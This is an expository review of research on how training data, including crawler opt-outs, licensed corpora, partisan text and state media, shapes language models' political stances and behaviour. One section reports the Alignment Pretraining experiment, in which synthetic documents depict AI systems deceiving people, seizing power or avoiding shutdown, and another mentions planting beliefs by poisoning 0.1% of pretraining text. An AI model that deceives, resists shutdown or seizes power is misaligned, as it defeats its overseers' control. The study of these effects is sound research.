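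An opt-out rule lets a developer use any text whose owner hasn't objected. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) followed a stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*, a dataset of eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. They included only text that is in the public domain or that its owner has licensed for anyone to use, change and share. They excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation, text written by language models, and sources where they doubted that the real owner had granted the licence.

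Selecting pages by robots.txt and selecting them by licence can give opposite results for the same site. Stack Exchange's robots.txt barred AI crawlers, so Fan and colleagues' filter removed its pages. But the Common Pile includes Stack Exchange posts, because their writers released them under an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues took the posts from copies that users had uploaded to the Internet Archive. They acknowledge that people who chose an open licence did not necessarily have AI training in mind.

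The open-licence rule has a much larger effect than opt-outs on whose writing a model learns from. The Common Pile contains scientific papers, court decisions, patents, British parliamentary debates since 1918, American books published before 1929, Wikipedia, and programmers' discussions. It has some openly licensed news but very little ordinary commercial journalism, and no general social media. Personal blogs and writing about hobbies are scarce, whereas filtering out blocked sites increased the share of blogs. A model trained on the Common Pile might therefore write more like an official or an academic, and might pick up some attitudes from a century ago, but nobody has tested this.

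To compare how different corpora affect a model's knowledge, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. One corpus was a filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on two tests of school and scientific knowledge. The Common Pile model did significantly worse on three tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because its corpus has so little informal writing.

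The two larger models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, have 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat older models of similar size and training budget on more than half the benchmarks. The second was trained on 2 trillion and performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2, even though its training data repeated some sources up to 16 times. These results show that openly licensed text can produce a competent small model, but the benchmarks test only knowledge, reasoning and programming, not which values or political positions the model's answers favour.

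### How to test for a difference in views

No published study compares the opinions of Apertus or the Comma models with those of a matched model trained on unfiltered text. The largest Swiss test of models' politics, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), gave a Swiss election questionnaire to 66 models but did not include Apertus. All 66 came from companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel.

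Researchers could make the comparison without training a large model from scratch. Apertus's builders have released its base models, so a team could continue training two copies of the same model, add text from blocked sites to only one copy's training data, and then ask both the same policy questions. The team would need to add enough of that text to have a measurable effect, which the news test with the small models did not do. The builders also released the 8B version of Apertus 1.5 as it was just before its charter training. Comparing it with the finished version would show how much that training changes the opinions in its answers.

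The choice of questions would also matter. On Barmettler's questionnaire, all 66 models scored to the left of the centre of the Swiss parliament. When eight leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, most agreed more with the centrist parties than with the left. Researchers who used only one of these tests could miss a change in a model's views that would show up on the other.

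## How closely models' political stances match their training data

Researchers don't have models that differ only in whether they learned from opted-out sites, so they have compared the policies supported in a model's training text with those the model supports in its answers. Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) made the largest such comparison in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* and extended it in a 2026 revision. They found that the text and the models both lean left, and on the same issues. One would expect this if models absorb their stances during pretraining, but the study compares existing models with existing corpora, so it cannot show that changing the text would change the answers.

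### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues needed models whose training text is public. They began with OLMo 2 and, in the revised paper, switched to its successor, OLMo 3. That model was trained first on a large corpus called Dolma 3 and then on a smaller, more selective one called Dolmino 3. The researchers also examined the text the Allen Institute used in post-training. For comparison, they added two older corpora and a model trained on each: RefinedWeb with Falcon 2, and the Pile with Pythia.

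These pretraining corpora are far too large to label in full, so in the original study the team randomly sampled 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each. To sample 200,000, a program keeps the first 200,000 documents it reads. It then adds each later document with probability 200,000/*k*, where *k* is the document's position in the corpus. Each time it adds one, it discards a random one of those it had kept. This gives every document the same chance of being in the final sample.

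In the revision, two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral by American standards. They based the label on the document's vocabulary (such as "estate tax" or "death tax"), the policies it favoured and what it left out. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, it got the left or right label. If one labelled it left and the other right, it got Gemma's label.

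Ceron and colleagues tested the labels on American news articles that human experts had rated. Qwen correctly labelled 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones, and Gemma correctly labelled 50% and 68%. The researchers note that the models often labelled left-leaning documents as neutral, so the study may undercount them.

Each model also assigned a side to about a tenth of the neutral articles. At that error rate, mistakes alone could account for every political label in the pretraining corpora, where only about 5% of documents received one. The error rate on the corpora is probably much lower, because most neutral documents there have nothing to do with politics. Many are programming exercises or sports reports, which are easier to recognise as neutral than a balanced article about taxes.

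The four pretraining corpora contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The imbalance was greater in OLMo 3's two post-training sets, at about 4.5 and 6.3 to 1, but political documents made up only about 2.5% of those sets.

A count of documents by news outlet supported the same conclusion. Among documents from outlets with a known leaning, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the corpus. This support is weaker than it seems, because the list of outlets contained 74 left-leaning ones and only 20 right-leaning ones.

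The left-leaning and right-leaning documents also came from different mixes of sites. Among the 25 largest sources in OLMo 2's main corpus, major news outlets supplied 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones, while blogs supplied 12% and 17%, respectively. News sites restrict crawlers more often than blogs do, so blocking could remove more left-leaning than right-leaning text even if left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets blocked at the same rate.

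### Comparing stances issue by issue

A document's overall leaning doesn't show which policies it supports, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight policy issues. They had a language model decide whether each document discussed an issue and, if so, whether it supported the policy, opposed it or took no side. They checked the labels against 200 human-annotated documents. Precision averaged 0.77 across the issues, meaning that roughly 77% of the labels of each kind were correct. This figure is approximate because only 26 to 68 of the 200 documents took a side on any one issue.

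A corpus's stance on an issue depends on how many documents support the policy and how many oppose it:

share in support = supporting documents / (supporting + opposing documents)

The revision gives the counts for OLMo 2's data, RefinedWeb and the Pile, which produce these shares.

| Policy | The Pile | RefinedWeb | OLMo 2, main pretraining corpus | OLMo 2, first post-training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
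| Larger welfare state | 68% | 68% | 77% | 92% |
| International cooperation | 59% | 61% | 62% | 86% |
| More environmental protection | 77% | 79% | 80% | 97% |
| Civil rights and minority protections | 75% | 76% | 79% | 97% |
| Law and order | 42% | 43% | 42% | 31% |
| Free markets and deregulation | 27% | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| Spending cuts and debt reduction | 27% | 29% | 22% | 23% |
| Limits on immigration | 46% | 46% | 41% | 16% |

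On all eight issues, more documents took the left-wing side than the right-wing side. The margins in the pretraining corpora were narrow on immigration and on law and order, and wide on the environment and the economy.

The team measured the models' stances using 239 statements from voting advice applications, websites that ask voters about policies and match them with parties. They gave each model every statement in 72 wordings and sampled 30 answers per wording, for a total of more than half a million answers per model. Agreement could count for or against a policy, depending on the statement, so agreeing that the state should raise unemployment benefits, for example, would count as support for a larger welfare state.

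Ceron and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each model's stances and those in its training text. If xᵢ is the corpus's score on issue *i*, yᵢ is the model's score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the eight issues, the correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation between the scores is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs.

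| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3, after the first post-training stage | Example conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after the second stage | Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, finished assistant | Pairs of better and worse answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
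| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

### What a correlation over eight issues can establish

With only eight issues, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Six of the seven do, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. But the confidence intervals are wide, and Falcon 2's true correlation could be anything from moderate to almost perfect.

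High correlations may also show only that the text and the models both lean left. Calculations from the published counts show that if a model took the left-wing side equally strongly on every issue, its stances would correlate at 0.90 to 0.96 with those of the Pile, RefinedWeb and OLMo 2's two pretraining corpora. The correlations for OLMo 3's base model, 0.91 and 0.92, are no better than this hypothetical model's. They are therefore weak evidence that a model learns how strongly its training text favours each policy.

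These results also don't show that a model learned its stances from its own corpus rather than a similar one. The stances in the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.93 to 0.997, so OLMo 3 would probably match RefinedWeb almost as well as it matches Dolma 3.

A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are overall. If all of a model's scores moved halfway towards neutral, r would stay the same. Researchers would have to compare the scores themselves to tell whether a model's leaning had generally weakened after the closures.

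Pythia's correlation of 0.66 falls just short of statistical significance, probably because the model often failed to give a usable answer. On four of the eight issues, its answers showed no statistically significant stance. The Pile, Pythia's training data, is unlikely to be the reason, since its stances correlate at 0.997 with those of RefinedWeb, which Falcon 2 matched fairly well.

Other base models are also hard to question because they continue text, so they may follow a policy statement with another statement or a list of questions instead of agreeing or disagreeing. Ceron and colleagues wrote prompts for the models to complete, but OLMo 3's base model still had no significant stance on two issues. A weak stance in a base model may therefore mean only that the model didn't follow the question.

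OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, which Ceron and colleagues take as evidence that pretraining established most of the match. This is plausible, but the post-training text also leans that way, and more strongly on several issues. The comparison therefore cannot show how much each kind of text contributes, or whether post-training would override a change in the pretraining corpus.

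### A test with 32 court cases

Asking more and narrower questions better tests whether models match the detail of their training text. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. For example, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

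The team searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Meta's Llama 3 70B then scored each document from 1 to 5 on how strongly it supported the court's decision. The team also put every case to each of eight models 30 times, varying the format and the order of the options.

The political stances of two versions of OLMo correlated with those in their training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. With 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 0.63 runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.80. The match is weaker than the one Ceron and colleagues found, but the evidence for it is stronger.

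Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models matched the corpora more closely than they matched the survey respondents. They used Williams's test, which accounts for both correlations involving the same model. Both versions of OLMo were significantly closer to Dolma than to the general public, Democrats or Republicans. This makes it less likely that OLMo matched Dolma simply by leaning left, since it should then have matched the Democrats well too.

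GPT-4o's stances correlated significantly with those in Dolma and two other open corpora, although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Six of the eight models showed the same pattern, so this method cannot identify which corpus a model learned from. Llama 3 70B scored the documents and was also one of the models tested. If the models interpret legal questions the way it does, the correlations will be too high. Its scores agreed reasonably well with a human annotator's, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but shared errors are still possible.

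### Answers that change with the wording

All these comparisons depend on models answering consistently, which they often don't. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire of 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. When the prompts didn't require the models to choose one of these answers, five of the ten gave a valid answer to at most one statement. In a sample of the invalid answers, 63% presented arguments for both sides.

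Even slight rewording changed the answers of the models that did choose. Across ten versions of the opening question, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 14. The shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. The models' answers also changed when Röttger and colleagues let them write freely. Because few users ask a chatbot to pick from four options, the researchers recommend testing models on the kinds of requests people make.

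Defenders of the questionnaire usually argue that a model's overall political leaning is stable even if its exact position isn't. In the rewording test, both models stayed in the left-wing, socially liberal quarter of the chart. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case, citing David Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on many political tests. It accepts that forced-choice questions miss much of what a model would write in an open answer.

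Closures would probably have a small effect on models' political stances, so measuring it takes more than a test that consistently shows which way a model leans. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports about 3,000 tests on models further trained on eight datasets, and finds no significant effect of the type of dataset. Either the extra text barely changed the models' politics, or the questionnaire was too noisy to detect the change.

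Ceron and colleagues largely remove the effect of wording by averaging each model's answers over 72 versions of each statement. The models still had to agree or disagree, so the scores are better evidence of a model's general political leaning than of how it would advise someone who asks about immigration.

### Older and newer corpora

Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute released with OLMo 3 in 2025, leans the same way on all eight issues as two older corpora, the Pile and RefinedWeb. Its stances correlate with theirs at 0.95 and 0.96. The Pile dates from 2020, and RefinedWeb also predates GPTBot. If the closures had already had a large effect on political text, Dolma 3's stances should differ more from those of the older corpora.

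This counts against a large effect so far, but newer corpora usually include many old crawls, which could hide a modest one.

The corpora differ somewhat in how strongly they lean left. OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus had 2.75 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, while OLMo 3's two corpora had at most 2.55. The documents in The Pile and RefinedWeb also differ significantly from those in both of OLMo 3's corpora in how strongly they support international cooperation and oppose free markets. Left-leaning news outlets supplied 1.34% of the documents in RefinedWeb and 1.09% in Dolma 3, while right-leaning outlets supplied 0.22% and 0.20%.

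Blocking might explain part of these differences, but so might the builders' choice of sources and filters. Ceron and colleagues also replaced their labelling models between the two versions of the study, which could account for the lower ratio in OLMo 3's corpora. A fairer test would apply the same filters and labelling method to crawls from different years.

### When independent news closes and state media stay open

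FineWeb makes that kind of comparison possible. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used it to study state media in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counting pages from news outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence, including public broadcasters such as the BBC. The State Media Monitor database classifies these outlets as editorially independent or controlled.

Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English FineWeb in 2013, about 60% from late 2016 to mid-2024, and 93% by mid-2025. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling, but they inferred it from the page counts and did not trace each outlet's robots.txt.

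The figures depend partly on the labels, because the study applies the 2025 labels to every year. The database had just reclassified the US government's broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rose from 33% to 82%.

State media made up 0.36% of pages in the English corpus in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the controlled outlets' shares gives a rise in controlled media from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, and a fall in independent state media from 0.22% to 0.01%. English-language models built from recent crawls are therefore trained on much less public broadcasting and only slightly more controlled media. State media make up a larger share of pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian.

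Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied whether state media text affects models' answers. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that promotes the ideas of President Xi Jinping. They searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

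More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese portion. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the copied text in the corpus.

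Commercial models had probably learned from Chinese state media too. Given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases almost exactly. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often.

Waight and colleagues tested whether the text could change a model's answers by further training Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. The articles were added at the end of training, when new text tends to have more influence, so the effect in a commercial model could be much smaller.

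The team then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers after translation, without knowing the original language. On questions about China, they chose the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed the same pattern when a language model judged the answers.

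The same tendency appeared in a comparison of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, so this correlation does not establish a cause. People may also write more favourably about their own country for reasons unrelated to state control.

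Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, so their articles are more likely to enter training data than those of publishers that restrict access. The Chinese case shows how much free, widely repeated state text can influence a model. It doesn't measure the effect of crawler restrictions, because censorship is the main reason independent reporting is scarce in Chinese. English still has a great deal of other political writing, so losing public broadcasters' pages would probably affect a model's English answers much less.

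## Experiments that change the training text and measure the model's views

Ceron and colleagues compared models and corpora that already existed. To find out whether different text produces different answers, researchers have to train copies of one model on different text and test them all the same way. Several teams have done this, and their copies' answers differed, sometimes by a lot. But most of these teams trained each copy for a while on only the chosen text, whereas closures have changed the mix of a corpus by a few percentage points at most.

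### Partisan news and partisan subreddits

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment, described in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They took two small models without post-training, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued training copies of each on six collections of text. Three contained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news. The other three, of roughly 33 to 47 million tokens each, contained posts from left-leaning, non-political and right-leaning subreddits. The team got the posts through Pushshift, which Reddit cut off in the month the paper appeared. They removed hateful posts because they wanted to test ordinary partisan writing.

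They tested each copy with the Political Compass Test, which gives a social and an economic score from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). GPT-2 wrote a reply to each of the test's statements, and a classifier judged whether the reply agreed. RoBERTa only fills in missing words, so it filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement".

Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Text from left-leaning subreddits caused the biggest change, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most changes were far smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news moved them by 0.64 and 0.61. Training for longer or on more text did not push the scores to the extremes.

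The age of the text also mattered. Feng and colleagues split their collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. Closures mainly withhold recent text, so a developer left with old archives may miss such changes.

The team then trained five versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and false claims. Accuracy on one hate speech dataset was between 88.3% and 88.8% for all five. On false claims, accuracy was 88.8% for the original and 86.0% for the version trained on right-leaning subreddits.

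The versions differed more in which mistakes they made. Those trained on left-leaning text were 1 to 2 points better at recognising hate speech against Black people, while those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better when the target was white people. Hate speech against men was an exception to this pattern, as the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text did worst of the four partisan versions. Versions trained on left-leaning text were stricter about false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient towards outlets such as CNN, and the reverse was true of those trained on right-leaning text.

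Later work gives more support for the direction of these shifts than for their size. Feng and colleagues reworded their prompts and found the answers "moderately stable", but Röttger and colleagues have since shown how much answers to this questionnaire depend on wording, so many of the shifts of under a point could be noise. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are also very small by today's standards, and nobody used them as assistants.

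### The same articles from two encyclopedias

A newer experiment avoids some of these problems. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two of Alibaba's assistants, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on 52,304 articles about politics. They trained one copy of each model on the articles from Wikipedia and the other on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with Grok. Each copy trained on about 165 to 172 million tokens.

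The team had simulated users argue with the models for five turns, rather than asking the models for their opinions. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. Other language models then judged whether the model being tested had accepted the argument, and their judgments agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 100 replies.

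The table shows how much more often each model accepted left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users' arguments, in percentage points. A negative number means the model accepted the right-wing users' arguments more often.

| Model | Before the extra training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Neither figure in the last column differs significantly from zero, so training on Grokipedia removed the gap without creating an opposite one. Training on Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, which suggests that some of the change comes from further training on any encyclopedia. The fairest measure of the source's effect is therefore the difference between the last two columns, which is 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger.

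This experiment is the strongest evidence so far that changing the source of training text, while keeping the subjects the same, can alter how a model treats political arguments. It is less clear that the articles' political slant caused the change, because a language model wrote Grokipedia and people wrote Wikipedia, so the two also differ in style. The experiment also does not show whether the models' own stances moved by a similar amount.

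Waight and colleagues had similarly found that training Llama 2 on Chinese state media made it more favourable to China's government. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese. A change in the text available in one language may therefore affect a model's answers in another.

### Low-quality posts from X

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on trivial but popular posts from X damages a model. The posts came from a set of a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. Junk posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts were over 100 tokens long and had no such reactions. The researchers trained four assistants, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on up to 1.22 million tokens of these posts and then on 5,000 instruction-following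 examples.

The researchers tested the models on reasoning, finding information in long texts and resisting harmful requests. They also gave the models TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test built around everyday situations. For Llama 3 8B, they varied the proportion of junk as well.

| Llama 3 8B's score out of 100 | Before training on posts | No junk | 20% junk | 50% junk | 80% junk | All junk |
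|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

The evidence for the loss in reasoning is fairly convincing, because the score falls steadily as the proportion of junk rises. Junk posts are both shorter and more popular, but popularity seems to matter apart from length. When the team selected posts by popularity alone, the junk-trained model scored 16.6 points below the control, compared with 10.0 points for length alone. In most of the failures, the model skipped some or all of its reasoning.

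The personality results are much weaker. Training on long, unpopular posts alone raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, and junk then raised it by about as much again. The score also fell at 50% junk before rising sharply at 80%. When Xing and colleagues instead defined junk by GPT-4o-mini's judgment of each post's quality, the score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with all junk. If the model had absorbed the trait from the posts, the score should not vary so erratically with the share of junk.

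Xing and colleagues defend TRAIT by arguing that it tests the decisions a model makes in concrete situations, not how the model describes itself. But a model that has stopped reasoning before it answers may choose different options without having acquired anything like a personality. The extra training may also have undone part of the assistants' post-training, since training on control posts alone made Llama 3 more likely to comply with harmful requests.

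The team asked no questions about policy, so the study cannot show whether X's posts would make a model more left-wing or right-wing. It does suggest that some of the X posts that developers cannot train on would have made their models worse.

### What a model reads about AI

The experiments described so far trained models on additional text after pretraining had finished. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens each, followed by another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. The training text was meant to differ between models only in its content about AI systems.

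The team trained four models. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the third and fourth, the team added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of the text, including invented news articles, research papers and stories. The third model's documents showed AI systems deceiving people or seizing power, while the fourth's showed them facing the same temptations but behaving well.

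The researchers then put the models in the position of an AI assistant and gave them 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these questions and used the rest to test whether any effect extended to questions the documents weren't written for. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

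| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AI behaving well had a large effect that extended to new questions, while the effect of adding examples of AI behaving badly was small and limited to the original questions. The second effect may have been small because the ordinary web already contains plenty of fiction and commentary about dangerous AI.

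In this research, the filtered model most closely resembles one trained after websites restrict access. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, close to the 8% of tokens that Fan and colleagues' opt-out filter removed, and the model's answers changed by 14 to 18 points. But Tice and colleagues removed nearly everything on one subject and then asked the model about that subject, whereas opt-outs remove only part of the text on each of thousands of subjects.

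The study was also limited to one model of each kind because the team lacked the resources to train more, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance between training runs. And having a model choose between two actions gives little evidence of how it would behave in a long task.

### The dose problem

Most of these experiments used far more concentrated text than any closure produces. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's FineWeb figures below compare the dataset's 2020 and 2025 crawls.

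| Experiment or corpus | What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Partisan news or Reddit posts added | 100% of the further training |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | Political articles from one encyclopedia added | 100% of the further training |
| Xing and colleagues | Popular short posts added | 20% to 100% of the posts used |
| Tice and colleagues | Stories about AI added | About 1% of all training text |
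| FineWeb | Hyperpartisan share | Up 3.3 points among sites with a political score |
| FineWeb | Share from highly factual outlets | Down 0.2 points |

Replacing Wikipedia with Grokipedia moved the smaller Qwen model by 14.4 points. If the effect were proportional to the amount of text replaced, replacing 3.3% of that text would move the model by about half a point. The experiment's margin of error was 2.5 points either way, so the team could not have detected a change that small. They would have needed roughly 25 times as many questions to reduce the margin to half a point.

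Researchers also usually add their text at the end of training, when it has the most influence, whereas text that disappears from ordinary crawls would have been spread throughout training. Tice and colleagues measured the effect of timing by adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of training. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, almost as low as the 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many such tokens spread throughout its training.

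Small changes could matter more than this calculation suggests. Xing and colleagues cite earlier work in which manipulating 0.1% of the pretraining text was enough to implant beliefs that survived post-training. That text was designed to have an effect, as were the roughly 2,800 documents that Tice and colleagues wrote for each question and each direction. The articles that disappear when a newspaper blocks crawlers, however, do not all make the same point.

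It is also unclear whether the share of the text or the absolute amount matters more, which Tice and colleagues list as an open question. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Apertus's, a 0.2% change is 30 billion tokens, more than five times the amount of synthetic text they added.

The average for a whole corpus can also hide a much larger change on one subject. Suppose a corpus has 400 newspaper articles about a proposed pipeline, half of them critical, and 100 pages from campaign sites that all oppose it. Then 60% of the documents are against the pipeline. If 58% of the newspaper articles disappear, matching the share of neutral outlets that barred GPTBot, that figure rises to 69%. The document counts are invented, but a nine-point change on one subject could leave the corpus average almost unchanged.

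Models may exaggerate such a change. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers to survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On questions that the training had covered, the models favoured the more common side by more than its share of the examples. On new questions the effect was weaker and came mostly from changes in share between 30% and 70%, so the models' views may be most sensitive to a small shift when a subject is evenly divided. The exaggeration mostly went away when the models reasoned before answering.

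Liu and colleagues varied the text used in post-training, and their results may not hold for pretraining. Researchers could repeat the experiment by pretraining models on crawled text and changing the political mix by 1, 3 or 10 percentage points. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a similar pretraining experiment, in which small models got between 0% and 25% of their text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, in steps of 5 percentage points. Each step is larger than the political shift in FineWeb.

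### How much post-training overrides

Even if a closure changes a base model, users of the finished assistant may never notice, because post-training can quickly change a model's stances. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions during post-training, covering 11 contested topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

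Li and colleagues' results depended heavily on which example answers the models learned from. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the smallest Llama model's rate of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, barely changed the same model's rate of neutral answers but raised its support for immigration by 15 points. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach a view on immigration. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a small amount of deliberately slanted example data moved a model's positions across topics.

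Developers usually follow this with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training generally changed the model's stances less, because the two answers in a standard pair tend to express the same values. However, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

Liu and colleagues tested whether later training can erase a preference. They made 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from one that always sided with Republicans to one that sided with Democrats 99% of the time. A second round of training on example answers, with the two parties about equally represented, brought every version close to an even split. Preference training on a balanced set left them near where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split.

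Other results show that the effects of earlier training can persist through later training. Tice and colleagues gave their four models identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. Xing and colleagues tried to repair a junk-trained model with 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but the model's reasoning score remained 17.3 points below its original level.

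The effect of pretraining can reverse after post-training. The model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned more clearly what bad behaviour is may be easier to train out of it. If political text works in the same way, a base model's political lean would not reliably predict the finished assistant's.

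These findings are compatible if post-training overrides earlier training mainly on the topics it covers. Liu and colleagues' second round of examples covered the questions they later asked. Tice and colleagues' post-training included many examples about toxic or dangerous requests but few about AI systems seeking power, the subject of their test. If so, a difference caused by closures would be least likely to survive on famous disputes such as abortion, which developers have good reason to cover, and more likely to survive on a regional or recent dispute that they overlooked.

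Post-training can also bring in views from other models, because developers often train a new model on the answers of an existing one. Liu and colleagues found that this passes on the existing model's political preferences even when the training text has no questions about opinions. The answers that Llama and Qwen models wrote for Apertus could have had the same effect.

### What written rules do to default answers

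Many developers write down how their models should behave and use the document to produce training data. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of principles, then is trained on the improved versions. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about the written rules before it answers. Apertus's builders had another model grade answers against their Swiss charter. Tice and colleagues used none of these methods, so a difference from pretraining might be less likely to survive training at a large company than in their experiment.

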